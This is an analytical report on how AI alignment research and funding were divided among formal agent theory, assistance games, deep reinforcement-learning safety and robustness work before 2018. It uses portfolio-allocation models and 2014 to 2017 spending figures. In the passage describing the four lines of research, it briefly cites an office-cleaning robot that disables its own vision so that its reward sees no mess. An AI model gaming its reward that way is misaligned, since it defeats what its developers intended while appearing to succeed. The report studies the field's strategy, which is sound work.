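# How well early AI alignment research was spread across possible kinds of AI, before 2018

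## Early alignment research and the problem of unknown AI designs

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the central question as how to create agents "that behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Much of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines as a system at least as intelligent as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. No such system existed when the field began. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) used "aligned" only for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. The definition based on intentions also covers the far weaker systems that many early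 researchers studied.

Before 2018, a few dozen alignment researchers, with a few million dollars a year between them, had to choose what to work on without knowing which methods would produce the first general AI. They divided their limited effort among projects that would be useful for different kinds of AI. This report is about how well those projects together covered the kinds that might have been built.

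### Why the design matters

A paradigm here is a family of methods that someone might use to build the first general AI. One is deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data. Another is brain emulation, which would copy the workings of a human brain into software. Researchers use "prosaic AGI" to mean a general AI that developers build from known methods, with no new idea about how intelligence works.

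Safety techniques do not always carry over from one kind of system to another. Engineers have mathematically proved that the entire United States federal system for avoiding aircraft collisions meets its specification, a process called formal verification. But Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that this is often not feasible for modern machine learning, where a program acquires its behaviour from data. An alignment researcher who worked only on verification in 2005 would have been relying on general AI turning out to be similar to collision-avoidance software.

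Everitt and colleagues say that researchers working on the safety of a future AGI can "only guess at the technology, algorithms, and structure" it will have. Researchers also have to guess whether it will be an agent, a single system that plans and acts to achieve a goal. Most theory in the field assumed that it would be. But the engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2017, in a private communication cited in Everitt and colleagues' review, that an increasingly automated process of AI research could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any such agent.

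Researchers usually defended starting early as a precaution. A city may require earthquake-safe buildings even where earthquakes are unlikely, and Everitt and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AGI. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that early work might "turn out to be irrelevant" but thought that making no preparations was substantially riskier. This is a reasonable argument for doing some early work, but it doesn't help researchers decide which work to do.

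Researchers dealt with the uncertainty in different ways. Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepted that most of the work of aligning a real system could hardly begin without a working design to study, so they looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face. Amodei and colleagues studied the learning systems of their day. They acknowledged that these were not the only possible paradigms, but expected similar problems to arise in other kinds of AI. Both groups were predicting how far work on one kind of system would help with another, and in 2016 nobody could test either prediction on a general AI.

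A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced machine intelligence. The reader thought that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. This supports experimenting on existing systems if they are primitive versions of what comes later, but the support is weaker if later systems follow a different paradigm.

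### Four lines of research

Most technical alignment work before 2018 falls into four lines of research, though the borders are loose.

Formal agent theory, also known as agent foundations or highly reliable agent design, is mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. For example, an agent might have to bet on the 50th digit of pi before calculating it. Ordinary probability theory offers little guidance here because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which would include the digit.

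An assistance game is a model in which a machine serves a person whose goals it must infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that people want coffee. The robot should help the person get coffee, not come to want coffee itself.

Deep reinforcement-learning safety deals with the failures of neural networks trained by trial and error to earn a numerical score, called a reward, for good results. Amodei and colleagues give the standard example of a robot that cleans offices. The robot may disable its own vision if its score depends on seeing no mess, or knock over a vase in its way if its score depends only on speed.

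Machine-learning robustness research aims to keep learned systems reliable on unusual inputs and on hostile ones, which an attacker has designed to make a system fail. As an example of an unusual input, the same cleaning robot might try to wash an office pet with soap because it had never encountered an animal in training.

An organisation's name is a poor guide to which line of research its staff worked on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers both reward failures and unfamiliar inputs. Organisations also sometimes gave the same problem different names. Everitt and colleagues note that MIRI placed the question of whether an agent keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it under "highly reliable agent design", while DeepMind placed it under "self-modification".

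### The main organisations

MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was the main center for research on formal agent theory. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied large-scale risks to humanity and employed a few technical AI safety researchers. It closed on 16 April 2024. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was the academic center for research on assistance games.

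Three industrial laboratories had small safety teams. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, had the largest by the end of 2016. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, and Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning group, each had the equivalent of about one full-time safety researcher.

Two other organisations matter mainly as funders. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, ran conferences and a grant programme. Open Philanthropy advised Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on giving away their fortune. It grew out of a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient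 Giving, 2025).

### From 2000 to December 2017

- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. Its formal mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, so it began as a project to build AI.
- 2005: Bostrom founded FHI.
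- 2011 and 2012: FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers, as Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recounts.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute took the name MIRI in January.
- 2014: FLI started in March. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on the risks from machines far more intelligent than people. On 23 December MIRI announced its programme of formal agent theory in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).
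- 2015: FLI brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico in January. Seeing how many of them thought safety important, the entrepreneur Elon Musk committed $10 million to research, as the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in the same year, and OpenAI opened in December.
- 2016: The papers on assistance games and on concrete problems both appeared in June. In July MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which would take about half of the institute's research time. CHAI opened later in the year.
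- 2017: FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. Open Philanthropy made large grants to OpenAI and MIRI, and toward the end of the year a new AI Alignment Prize began, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records. DeepMind researchers published their own collection of safety problems for learning agents.

The field grew quickly late in this period. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (February 2017), FHI and MIRI did almost all of the work in 2014, while more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes in 2016. The article noted that MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent project, and called for more people to take up the "Concrete Problems" agenda and others "for the sake of diversity of approach". How the field spread its effort was therefore already a concern at the time.

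Language models, neural networks trained to predict text, later became the basis of the leading AI systems. Early alignment researchers knew of such models but had little reason to focus on them. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues mentioned a language model in passing, as a system that might produce offensive text while rating it, with high confidence, as harmless. In 2018 Everitt and colleagues still called reinforcement learning the most promising framework for building AGI.

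### Judging a choice by what was known

Whether the early portfolio was a good decision depends on what researchers could have known at the time, not on how useful each part proved once language models had arrived. Suppose a stranger offers to toss a fair coin and pay $30 on heads, in return for a stake of $10. The average payout is $15, so the bet is sensible for anybody who can spare the stake. If the coin lands tails, the decision to bet was still sound, because nothing the bettor could have known pointed to tails. Similarly, staking $10 for a payout of only $12 on heads is a poor decision even if the coin lands heads, because the average payout is $6.

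A decision should therefore be judged ex ante, using only the information available at the time. For the early portfolio as a whole, the cut-off is 31 December 2017. By then, each of the four lines of research had published its problems, and that year's large grants had been made. Individual decisions may have an earlier cut-off. For example, MIRI wrote its 2014 agenda before the burst of machine-learning safety papers in 2016, so the agenda can't fairly be faulted for not citing them.

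Unlike a bettor on a fair coin, who knows the odds, a funder in 2015 had to estimate the odds that deep learning, brain emulation, or something nobody had thought of would lead to general AI. Judging the funder's decision ex ante therefore means checking whether those estimates fitted the evidence of the time. Progress in image recognition, video games and the board game Go was public by mid-2016, and Amodei and colleagues opened their paper with it. A funder who ignored such results would have decided badly by this standard, even if a different approach had eventually led to general AI.

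Documents written after 2017 can still be evidence of earlier facts. For example, Sandberg's 2024 history of FHI can establish whom the institute hired in 2011. However, the success of language models after 2017 does not prove that a funder should have expected it.

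## When it pays to spread research effort

A risk-neutral donor judges a gift only by the result it would achieve on average, even if it has a high chance of achieving nothing. Investors spread their savings over many companies because they fear a large loss. A risk-neutral donor doesn't have that fear, so they would need another reason to hedge, which here means funding work on several paradigms so that some of it is useful whichever one arrives.

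### The case for giving to one recipient

In *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) considered a donor choosing between the aid agency CARE and the American Cancer Society. A donor who gives the first $100 to CARE has judged that money does more good there. That gift hardly changes what CARE still needs, so the second $100 should go there as well. Landsburg added that the donor would have no reason to switch after hearing that somebody else had given to CARE.

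*The one charity theorem*, a short mathematical note, proves that a donor with a small budget does best by giving everything to one charity. When the budget is small, the total good done is close to a straight-line function of the amounts given, so each charity does a roughly fixed amount of good per dollar, and the donor should choose the one with the highest rate. This holds even if the rates are uncertain, because the donor can use the average of the rates that seem possible for each charity. Uncertainty about which AI paradigm will arrive therefore does not, on its own, justify giving a little to each.

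The proof assumes constant returns, where each dollar achieves as much as the one before. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* points out that this assumption fails when a donor gives a very large amount or supports a very small charity. Both conditions held in early alignment research. Elon Musk's $10 million was more than the whole field had been spending in a year. A donor with $5,000 could treat returns as constant, and should have given it all to the line of research where one more dollar did the most good. But the largest funders had to expect diminishing returns, because their own grants would use up the best opportunities.

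Returns don't always diminish. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard, where hauling away the last load takes about as much work as hauling away the first. Research is usually less predictable. In a series of posts for FHI, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefits of working on problems of unknown difficulty often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources, so each doubling of resources adds about the same benefit.

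Suppose solving a problem will cost somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion, and each doubling of spending within that range is equally likely to bring success. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a solution. Increasing it from $500 million to $1 billion adds about the same amount but costs 500 times as much. Cotton-Barratt extended the analysis from single problems to whole research fields.

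### A formula for dividing the budget

Let pⱼ be the probability that the first general AI comes from paradigm j, and let xᵢ be the share of the budget that goes to line of research i. The transfer rate tᵢⱼ is the fraction of line i's value that survives if paradigm j arrives. It runs from 0 for useless work to 1 for fully useful work. If paradigm j arrives, the amount of useful work available is

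Vⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢⱼ xᵢ

which is each line's budget share times its transfer rate, added up over all the lines. A function f converts useful work into benefit. The funder chooses shares that add up to 1 so as to maximise the expected benefit:

Σⱼ pⱼ f(Vⱼ)

In the simplest case, each line of research serves one paradigm completely and is useless for the others, so Vⱼ equals xⱼ. The last dollar spent on paradigm j then adds an expected benefit of pⱼ times the slope of f at xⱼ. At the best split, this benefit is the same for every funded paradigm, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar from one to another.

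With constant returns, f is a straight line and its slope never falls. A dollar spent on the likeliest paradigm is therefore always worth more than a dollar spent on any other, so it is best to spend the whole budget on that paradigm.

Logarithmic returns have slope 1/x, so the best allocation makes the ratio pⱼ/xⱼ the same for every paradigm. Since the probabilities and the shares each add up to 1, each share equals its probability.

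The power function f(x) = xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, is an intermediate case. Its slope is a·xᵃ⁻¹, and setting pⱼ·xⱼᵃ⁻¹ equal across paradigms makes each share proportional to pⱼ^(1/(1−a)). For the square root, a is 0.5 and the exponent is 2, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which the funder scales up to use the whole budget.

| Returns | Share for the paradigm with p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.2 |
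|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Power of 0.8 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Square root | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Two funders who agree on each paradigm's chances can still divide their money very differently if they disagree about how quickly returns fall as more is spent on one paradigm. The one who expects returns to fall slowly will put most of the money into the likeliest paradigm, despite being no more confident in it than the other funder.

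### Work that is useful for several paradigms

Some research may be partly useful whichever paradigm arrives. MIRI hoped its work would be, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* expresses the same hope. The formula shows how useful such general-purpose research has to be before it deserves funding.

If returns are logarithmic and the budget funds only specialist lines, one per paradigm, the best split gives each paradigm a share xⱼ equal to its probability pⱼ. Each specialist line has a transfer rate of 1, so a further dollar for any of them adds pⱼ/xⱼ, which is 1. A dollar for a general line with transfer rates gⱼ adds Σⱼ gⱼ pⱼ/xⱼ, which reduces to Σⱼ gⱼ. The general line is therefore worth funding if its transfer rates sum to more than 1 across all paradigms.

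This test does not depend on how likely each paradigm is. A general line's help with an unlikely paradigm counts as much as its help with a likely one, because the unlikely paradigm has less money and an extra dollar does more there. If a specialist line is only partly useful for its own paradigm, the funder should divide the general line's rate by the specialist's before adding. The test also assumes that every paradigm has a specialist line. Nobody can specialise in a paradigm that nobody has thought of, so general work is the only hedge there.

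Suppose there are two paradigms, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a general line with a transfer rate of 0.6 to both. The rates sum to 1.2, so the general line passes. If a share x goes to the specialist in the likelier paradigm and the rest to the general line, the expected benefit is

0.7 ln(0.6 + 0.4x) + 0.3 ln(0.6(1 − x))

Setting the slope to zero gives 0.28/(0.6 + 0.4x) = 0.3/(1 − x), so x = 0.25. The best split is 25 per cent for the specialist in the likelier paradigm and 75 per cent for the general line. The specialist in the less likely paradigm gets nothing, because a dollar there would add 0.67, compared with 1 for each of the other two.

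Without the general line, the more likely paradigm would have 0.70 units of useful work and the less likely one would have 0.30. With the general line, the more likely paradigm still has 0.70, but the less likely one has 0.45. This improvement is worth as much as a 13 per cent increase in the budget.

The best split is very sensitive to the transfer rate. In this example the general line should get nothing at a rate of 0.49, about 61 per cent at 0.51 and the whole budget at 0.7. Nobody before 2018 could estimate a transfer rate to within 0.02, but a mistake near the threshold does little harm, because at 0.51 funding the general line helps only about as much as a 1 per cent larger budget would.

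With constant returns, all the effort would go to the specialist line for the more likely paradigm. That line would be worth 0.7, while the general line would be worth its average transfer rate, 0.6.

Uncertainty about transfer rates matters more than uncertainty about the probabilities of paradigms. The formula is linear in pⱼ, so a funder can use the average probability without changing the result. But the transfer rate is inside f, so using its average can overstate the value of a general line. Suppose a paradigm has no specialist and depends entirely on a general line whose transfer rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. The average rate is 0.6, but under logarithmic returns the line is worth only as much as one with a known rate of about 0.45.

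### Early arrival and work by others

A funder may want to give extra weight to scenarios in which general AI arrives soon, because few other people will have worked on safety by then and each early contribution is a larger part of the total work. To include this in the formula, the funder splits each paradigm into an early and a late version and multiplies each version's probability by a weight, replacing pⱼ with wⱼpⱼ. If early arrival has a 20 per cent chance, a tenfold weight, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested, gives it 71 per cent of the total weight.

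Replaceability is how likely it is that others would have done the work anyway. Cotton-Barratt stressed that the value of an investment comes from comparing what would happen with it and without it. The useful work for paradigm j then becomes

Vⱼ = Bⱼ + Σᵢ tᵢⱼ(1 − rᵢ)xᵢ

where Bⱼ is the useful work others will do if the funder gives nothing, and rᵢ is the fraction of the funder's spending on line i that only replaces money from elsewhere. If a university would have paid for half of a project anyway, rᵢ is 0.5.

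In the earlier example, the three paradigms have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with one specialist line for each, logarithmic returns and no replacement. If other people already do work on the first paradigm equal to half the funder's budget, the funder's best split changes from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 25, 45 and 30 per cent, because it is now filling gaps in the whole field's work. So nobody can judge how well a single grant-maker has hedged by looking only at its own grants.

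Including Bⱼ also fixes a problem with the basic formula, which treats leaving any possible paradigm with no work as infinitely bad because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If others already do half a budget's worth of work on each of the three paradigms, the split becomes 75, 25 and 0, and the funder can sensibly ignore the least likely one.

Early scenarios deserve extra weight mainly because others will have done less work by then. A smaller Bⱼ already reflects this, so a funder who applies both adjustments in full counts it twice.

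### Spending some now and some later

Economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied a similar problem in weapons development. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, found that running several projects at once was most worthwhile when the technical advance was large, nobody was sure which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

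*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) extends a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design proves good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. There is a 60 per cent chance that it needs another $100 million and 50 months instead. If the air force builds several prototypes, it continues with a good one if there is one.

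| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is best. Scherer added a plan that Nelson had not considered, in which the air force builds one prototype at a time and starts another only if the last one disappoints. This plan costs the least but takes the longest.

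An alignment funder is in a weaker position than the air force, which can choose whichever design tests best. AI developers decide which kind of AI to build, and excellent safety work for one kind may be of little use if they build another. But a funder could watch which AI methods were making progress and move money to safety work on those.

To include this option, the funder chooses a first set of grants x now, and a second set y after seeing some news s. The aim is to choose x so as to maximise

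Σₛ Pr(s) × maxᵧ Σⱼ p(j|s) f(Vⱼ(x) + Vⱼ(y))

where p(j|s) is the probability of paradigm j after the news. Take two paradigms at 0.7 and 0.3 again, with logarithmic returns and only specialist lines. A funder who must spend everything today should split it 70 to 30. Now suppose that the funder can hold back half until it is certain which paradigm is coming. The whole of the first half should then go to the likelier paradigm. If that paradigm arrives, it gets the entire budget. If the other one does, it still gets the half in reserve, which is more than the 30 per cent it would have had.

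Money held in reserve is also a hedge, so a field that looks concentrated may be well prepared if its funders can still change course. Saving everything would be better still on these assumptions, but they leave out time. General AI might arrive before the funder spends the reserve, and money can't quickly produce experienced researchers in a line of work that nobody has pursued. A reserve is more useful if each line already has a small team that could grow.

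Scherer's calculations also support delaying some projects. When each project had a 1 per cent chance of success, spreading them over two rounds was substantially more profitable than running them all at once, though a third and fourth round added little. The case for going in stages is stronger when each finished project improves the prospects of later ones, and weaker when simultaneous projects can learn from each other.

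The American atomic bomb project shows why early rankings of research approaches deserve caution. Officials initially supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, and their view of which was best changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but by November 1942 officials had cancelled its production plant.

### How scientists divide themselves among methods

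In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. They all use X-rays because they agree that this gives an individual the better chance. In the story, only model-building could have worked, so they never find the structure. Although each chemist's choice was reasonable, the group would have done better to split between the two methods.

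Kitcher supposed that n people using method i succeed with probability pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)). Here pᵢ is the chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. For simplicity, Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both work, which makes them like rival paradigms of which only one arrives. If method 1 is the better, a group of N researchers should divide when

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

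and the best number to put on method 1 is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. With 30 researchers, chances of 0.6 and 0.2, and k at 0.1, about 20 should use the better method and 10 the other. The group's chance of success rises from 57 per cent, if all 30 use the better method, to about 65 per cent. But a group of only ten researchers should all use the better method. A small field has less reason to hedge, because its favourite method is still far from crowded.

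Scientists who want a prize may divide themselves quite well between methods without a plan. Each has a smaller chance of winning in a crowded group, so some will switch to the neglected method. Kitcher concluded that ambition can sometimes serve a scientific community better than simply wanting to follow the most promising approach.

Later philosophers asked whether a community also benefits from having different kinds of researcher. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists moving over a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square was a research approach, and its height was the importance of what a scientist could discover there. The grid was flat except for two hills. "Followers" preferred squares others had already explored, while "mavericks" avoided them. Ten mavericks found both summits in 99 per cent of runs, and ten followers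 never did. Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised the explored share of the hills from 7 to 15 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon favoured a community of many followers and a few mavericks, because being a maverick is probably more costly in real life. They cautioned that their model left out the cost of research.

Much of this result came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the program sent followers to explored squares at least as good as their own, instead of only to better ones, so most followers stepped back and forth between two squares. With the error corrected, ten followers found both summits in 79 per cent of runs. When 50 mavericks were added to 100 corrected followers, the share of the hills that the followers explored fell from 23 to 21 per cent, so the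 whole improvement came from the mavericks' own exploring.

Alexander and colleagues also tried more complicated landscapes, and found that learning from others helped on only some of them. Nobody knows in advance which kind a real research field resembles. Thoma's *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (2015) used a different landscape model, in which a mixture of explorers and followers did help, with one restriction.

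This dispute matters less for funding than it may seem. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between people working on different projects and people choosing projects in different ways, and their criticism is about the latter. A funder dividing money among lines of research only needs people to work on different projects. Kitcher's argument for that depends on diminishing returns, not on researchers having different personalities.

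### A field of a few dozen people

The formula assumes that money can be divided into any amount, but a field can only assign whole researchers. Eleven per cent of a field of 30 people is about three researchers, who might be enough to write useful mathematics but too few to train large neural networks, review each other's work and teach newcomers.

Kitcher considered this possibility with a second curve, on which the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly once enough researchers have joined, and finally levels off. Suppose 30 researchers can choose between two methods that, when fully staffed, have a 50 and a 40 per cent chance of success. If a method needs all 30 people to be fully staffed, an even split gives a combined chance of 45 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent from putting everyone on the better method. If 15 people are enough, the even split gives 90 per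 cent. The case for spreading effort can therefore depend almost entirely on the minimum team size, which early funders had little evidence about.

When the first dollars spent on a line of research add less than later ones, comparing the value of one more dollar in each line can mislead. The first dollar for a line nobody works on looks nearly worthless, even if a full team there would be very valuable. A funder should instead compare whole portfolios, with each line either at a workable size or left out. Kitcher noted that individuals face the same difficulty, since one person who leaves a popular method can't make a neglected one succeed alone. A laboratory director can overcome this by moving a whole group, and a funder can do something similar with a grant large enough to start a team.

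Researchers are not interchangeable either. Kitcher left out differences in talent and interest, and mentioned retraining as an obstacle to moving scientists between fields. A logician working on formal agent theory at MIRI could not quickly become an expert in deep reinforcement learning, and might have left alignment research altogether if asked to. Under the formula, moving that researcher's salary to another line of research would then be a gain only if someone suitable was available to hire.

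The formula also adds the lines of research together, as if useful work in one could always replace the same amount in another. In practice, two lines might solve the same problem, or each might be of little use without the other. For example, a theory of what goals a machine should have does little good if nobody can train a machine to pursue them.

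## How money and researchers were divided from 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, from February 2017, is the most complete record of early spending. It covers projects that explicitly aimed to reduce the risk from machine superintelligence. Where possible, it counts money in the year the work took place, not the year a funder announced the grant.

By this count, total spending on AI safety was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Some of this paid for ethics, outreach, training and strategy research, such as FHI's work on the long-term consequences of advanced AI. Technical research made up 54 per cent of the total in 2014 and 71 per cent in 2016.

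Two forecasts of total spending in 2017 differ: spending by field adds up to $9.09 million, but a chart heading gives $10.5 million. About $1 million of the difference is the expected budget of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, which Farquhar included only in the chart. The other $0.4 million is unexplained. Even if it was all for technical research, it would raise the technical forecast of $5.66 million by less than a tenth.

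### Spending by line of research

Farquhar sorted projects by field and type of employer, not by the four lines of research compared here. The individual entries fit those lines roughly as follows, in millions of dollars, with each group's share of technical spending in brackets.

| Group | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal agent theory: MIRI, including its FLI award | 0.95 (100%) | 1.65 (70%) | 1.84 (39%) | 2.08 (37%) |
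| Deep reinforcement-learning safety: DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | 0 | 0.70 (30%) | 1.60 (34%) | 2.10 (37%) |
| Assistance games: CHAI and Stuart Russell's FLI award | 0 | 0 | 0.18 (4%) | 0.61 (11%) |
| Mixed academic work, including robustness: 19 other FLI awards | 0 | 0 | 1.04 (22%) | 0.87 (15%) |
| All technical research | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |

MIRI's share of the money fell from all of it to a little over a third, even though its budget more than doubled. Nobody cut formal agent theory, but the field became more varied because most of the new money went to other work. Annual technical spending grew by $4.71 million between 2014 and the 2017 forecast. Industry teams account for 45 per cent of that growth, MIRI for 24 per cent, mixed academic projects for 18 per cent and assistance games for 13 per cent.

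The figure of 100 per cent for MIRI's share in 2014 is a little too high. Farquhar put FHI's whole $0.8 million budget under strategy, although FHI employed a few technical safety researchers. If a quarter of that budget was technical, MIRI's share was 83 per cent.

MIRI also spent some of its money on machine learning, the subject of its second agenda. But most of what it published in 2017 was still formal agent theory, so the table doesn't split its budget between the two.

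CHAI is also hard to classify. Farquhar groups it with the industry teams under deep reinforcement learning, but describes its programme as inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out somebody's goals from their behaviour and is much closer to assistance games. If CHAI stayed with the industry teams, their share of the 2017 forecast would be 46 per cent and that of assistance games would be 2 per cent.

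The mixed academic group is the hardest to interpret. Six of its 19 projects were about keeping learned systems reliable, and they cost about $0.39 million in 2016. Machine-learning robustness in the strict sense therefore received about 8 per cent of technical spending that year and 6 per cent of the 2017 forecast. Another seven projects, on giving machines human values, cost about the same as the six on robustness. The remaining six covered software verification, explaining an AI's decisions, human oversight and a few less common topics.

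These low shares for robustness include only research that people worried about superintelligence were paying for. Farquhar left out mainstream computer science on subjects such as verification, because its relevance was hard to assess and its budgets hard to find. In the formula for dividing a budget, such research belongs in Bⱼ, the useful work that others do anyway. Counting just $2 million of it in 2017 would make the mixed academic group the largest of the four.

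### The effective number of lines

A single figure can summarise how evenly the field spread its money. The effective number of lines is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / Σᵢ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the fraction of spending that goes to line i. If one line has all the money, N is 1. If four lines have a quarter each, N is 4. A line with very little money hardly counts, so two lines with 90 and 10 per cent give an N of only 1.2.

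For 2016 the calculation is

1 / (0.395² + 0.343² + 0.039² + 0.223²) = 3.1

The same calculation gives an N of 1 for 2014, 1.7 for 2015 and 3.2 for the 2017 forecast. N rose most in 2016, when university researchers began to spend their FLI awards. With only MIRI and the industry teams, N would have been 2.0 that year.

Counting the mixed academic projects as one line is artificial, but it has little effect on N. Counting each of the 19 projects separately would raise N for 2016 only to 3.6, because the projects were so small. Moving the seven projects on human values into the assistance games line would triple that line's share to 12 per cent and make N 3.2.

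MIRI's second agenda matters more. If half of MIRI's 2017 budget went to machine-learning work similar to that of the industry teams, formal agent theory would have 18 per cent of the money, deep reinforcement-learning safety would have 55 per cent, and N would fall to 2.7. MIRI's move toward machine learning may therefore have reduced variety in the field as a whole, even though it added variety within MIRI.

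N measures only how evenly money is spread across lines. Four equally funded lines would give an N of 4 even if all of them were useful only for deep learning. To work out how well the field had hedged, a funder would also need the transfer rates.

### Researchers and what they cost

MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and was still the largest technical group. DeepMind had the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers. Farquhar estimated the figure for OpenAI and Google Brain at between 0.5 and 1.5, using informal reports rather than company figures.

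The industry budgets in the table are headcounts converted into dollars. Farquhar assumed that each researcher cost a company about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. OpenAI's $0.45 million for 2016 was based on a guess that one person worked on safety full-time and another half-time. Google Brain's $0.15 million was for the equivalent of half a full-time researcher. Industry's share of technical spending in 2016 would fall from 34 to 21 per cent if each researcher cost $150,000, and rise to 51 per cent if each cost $600,000. N would change less, to 2.9 at the lower cost and 2.7 at the higher.

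MIRI's figures are better supported. In a 2016 review, Open Philanthropy put the institute's 2015 expenses at $1.65 million, the same as in the table, and its projected 2016 expenses at $1.8 million to $2 million.

The spending estimates probably overstate how much safety work the companies did, partly because most of DeepMind's safety researchers joined right at the end of 2016. The $1 million estimated for DeepMind that year would pay for more than three people for the whole year. If DeepMind's spending had stayed at its 2015 level of $0.4 million until those researchers arrived, industry's share in 2016 would have been about 25 per cent.

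High salaries also distort the spending figures. Several important researchers moved from MIRI, FLI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI. Farquhar noted that when a lightly funded researcher leaves a non-profit for OpenAI, the recorded cost of their work rises roughly tenfold. The field's output may hardly change, since the same person is still doing safety research. Part of the apparent shift toward deep reinforcement-learning safety therefore came from higher pay.

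The distortion is smaller when the comparison is with MIRI. MIRI's 2016 budget, which also covered other staff and running costs, came to about $260,000 per research fellow. University research was far cheaper. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), many of the FLI projects ran for three years and averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost.

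By a rough count, academic work made up a larger share of the field's researchers than of its funding. MIRI had seven researchers and the three companies had about 5.5 between them. Assuming that each of the 20 FLI technical projects outside MIRI paid for half a person, those projects supported ten. The FLI projects would then have had 44 per cent of the researchers, MIRI 31 per cent and industry 24 per cent, although the FLI projects had only a quarter of the money. However, 20 half-time posts at 14 institutions are not equivalent to a team of ten.

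### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 awards

Nearly all the academic spending in 2016 came from one competition. In July 2015, Tegmark announced 37 winning teams from almost 300 proposals (*And the winners are…*, 2015). They were to receive about $7 million over three years from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1.186 million.

The exact size of the round is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives a total of $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to $6.70 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. Sorted by topic, the listed awards were:

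| Topic | Awards | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values, ethics and oversight | 8 | $1.41m | 21% |
| Robustness, failure detection and explanation | 7 | $1.26m | 19% |
| Less common AI designs and self-policing agents | 3 | $0.35m | 5% |
| Software verification | 2 | $0.30m | 4% |
| Formal agent theory | 2 | $0.29m | 4% |
| Strategy centre led by Nick Bostrom | 1 | $1.50m | 22% |
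| Other strategy, economics, law and policy | 10 | $1.15m | 17% |
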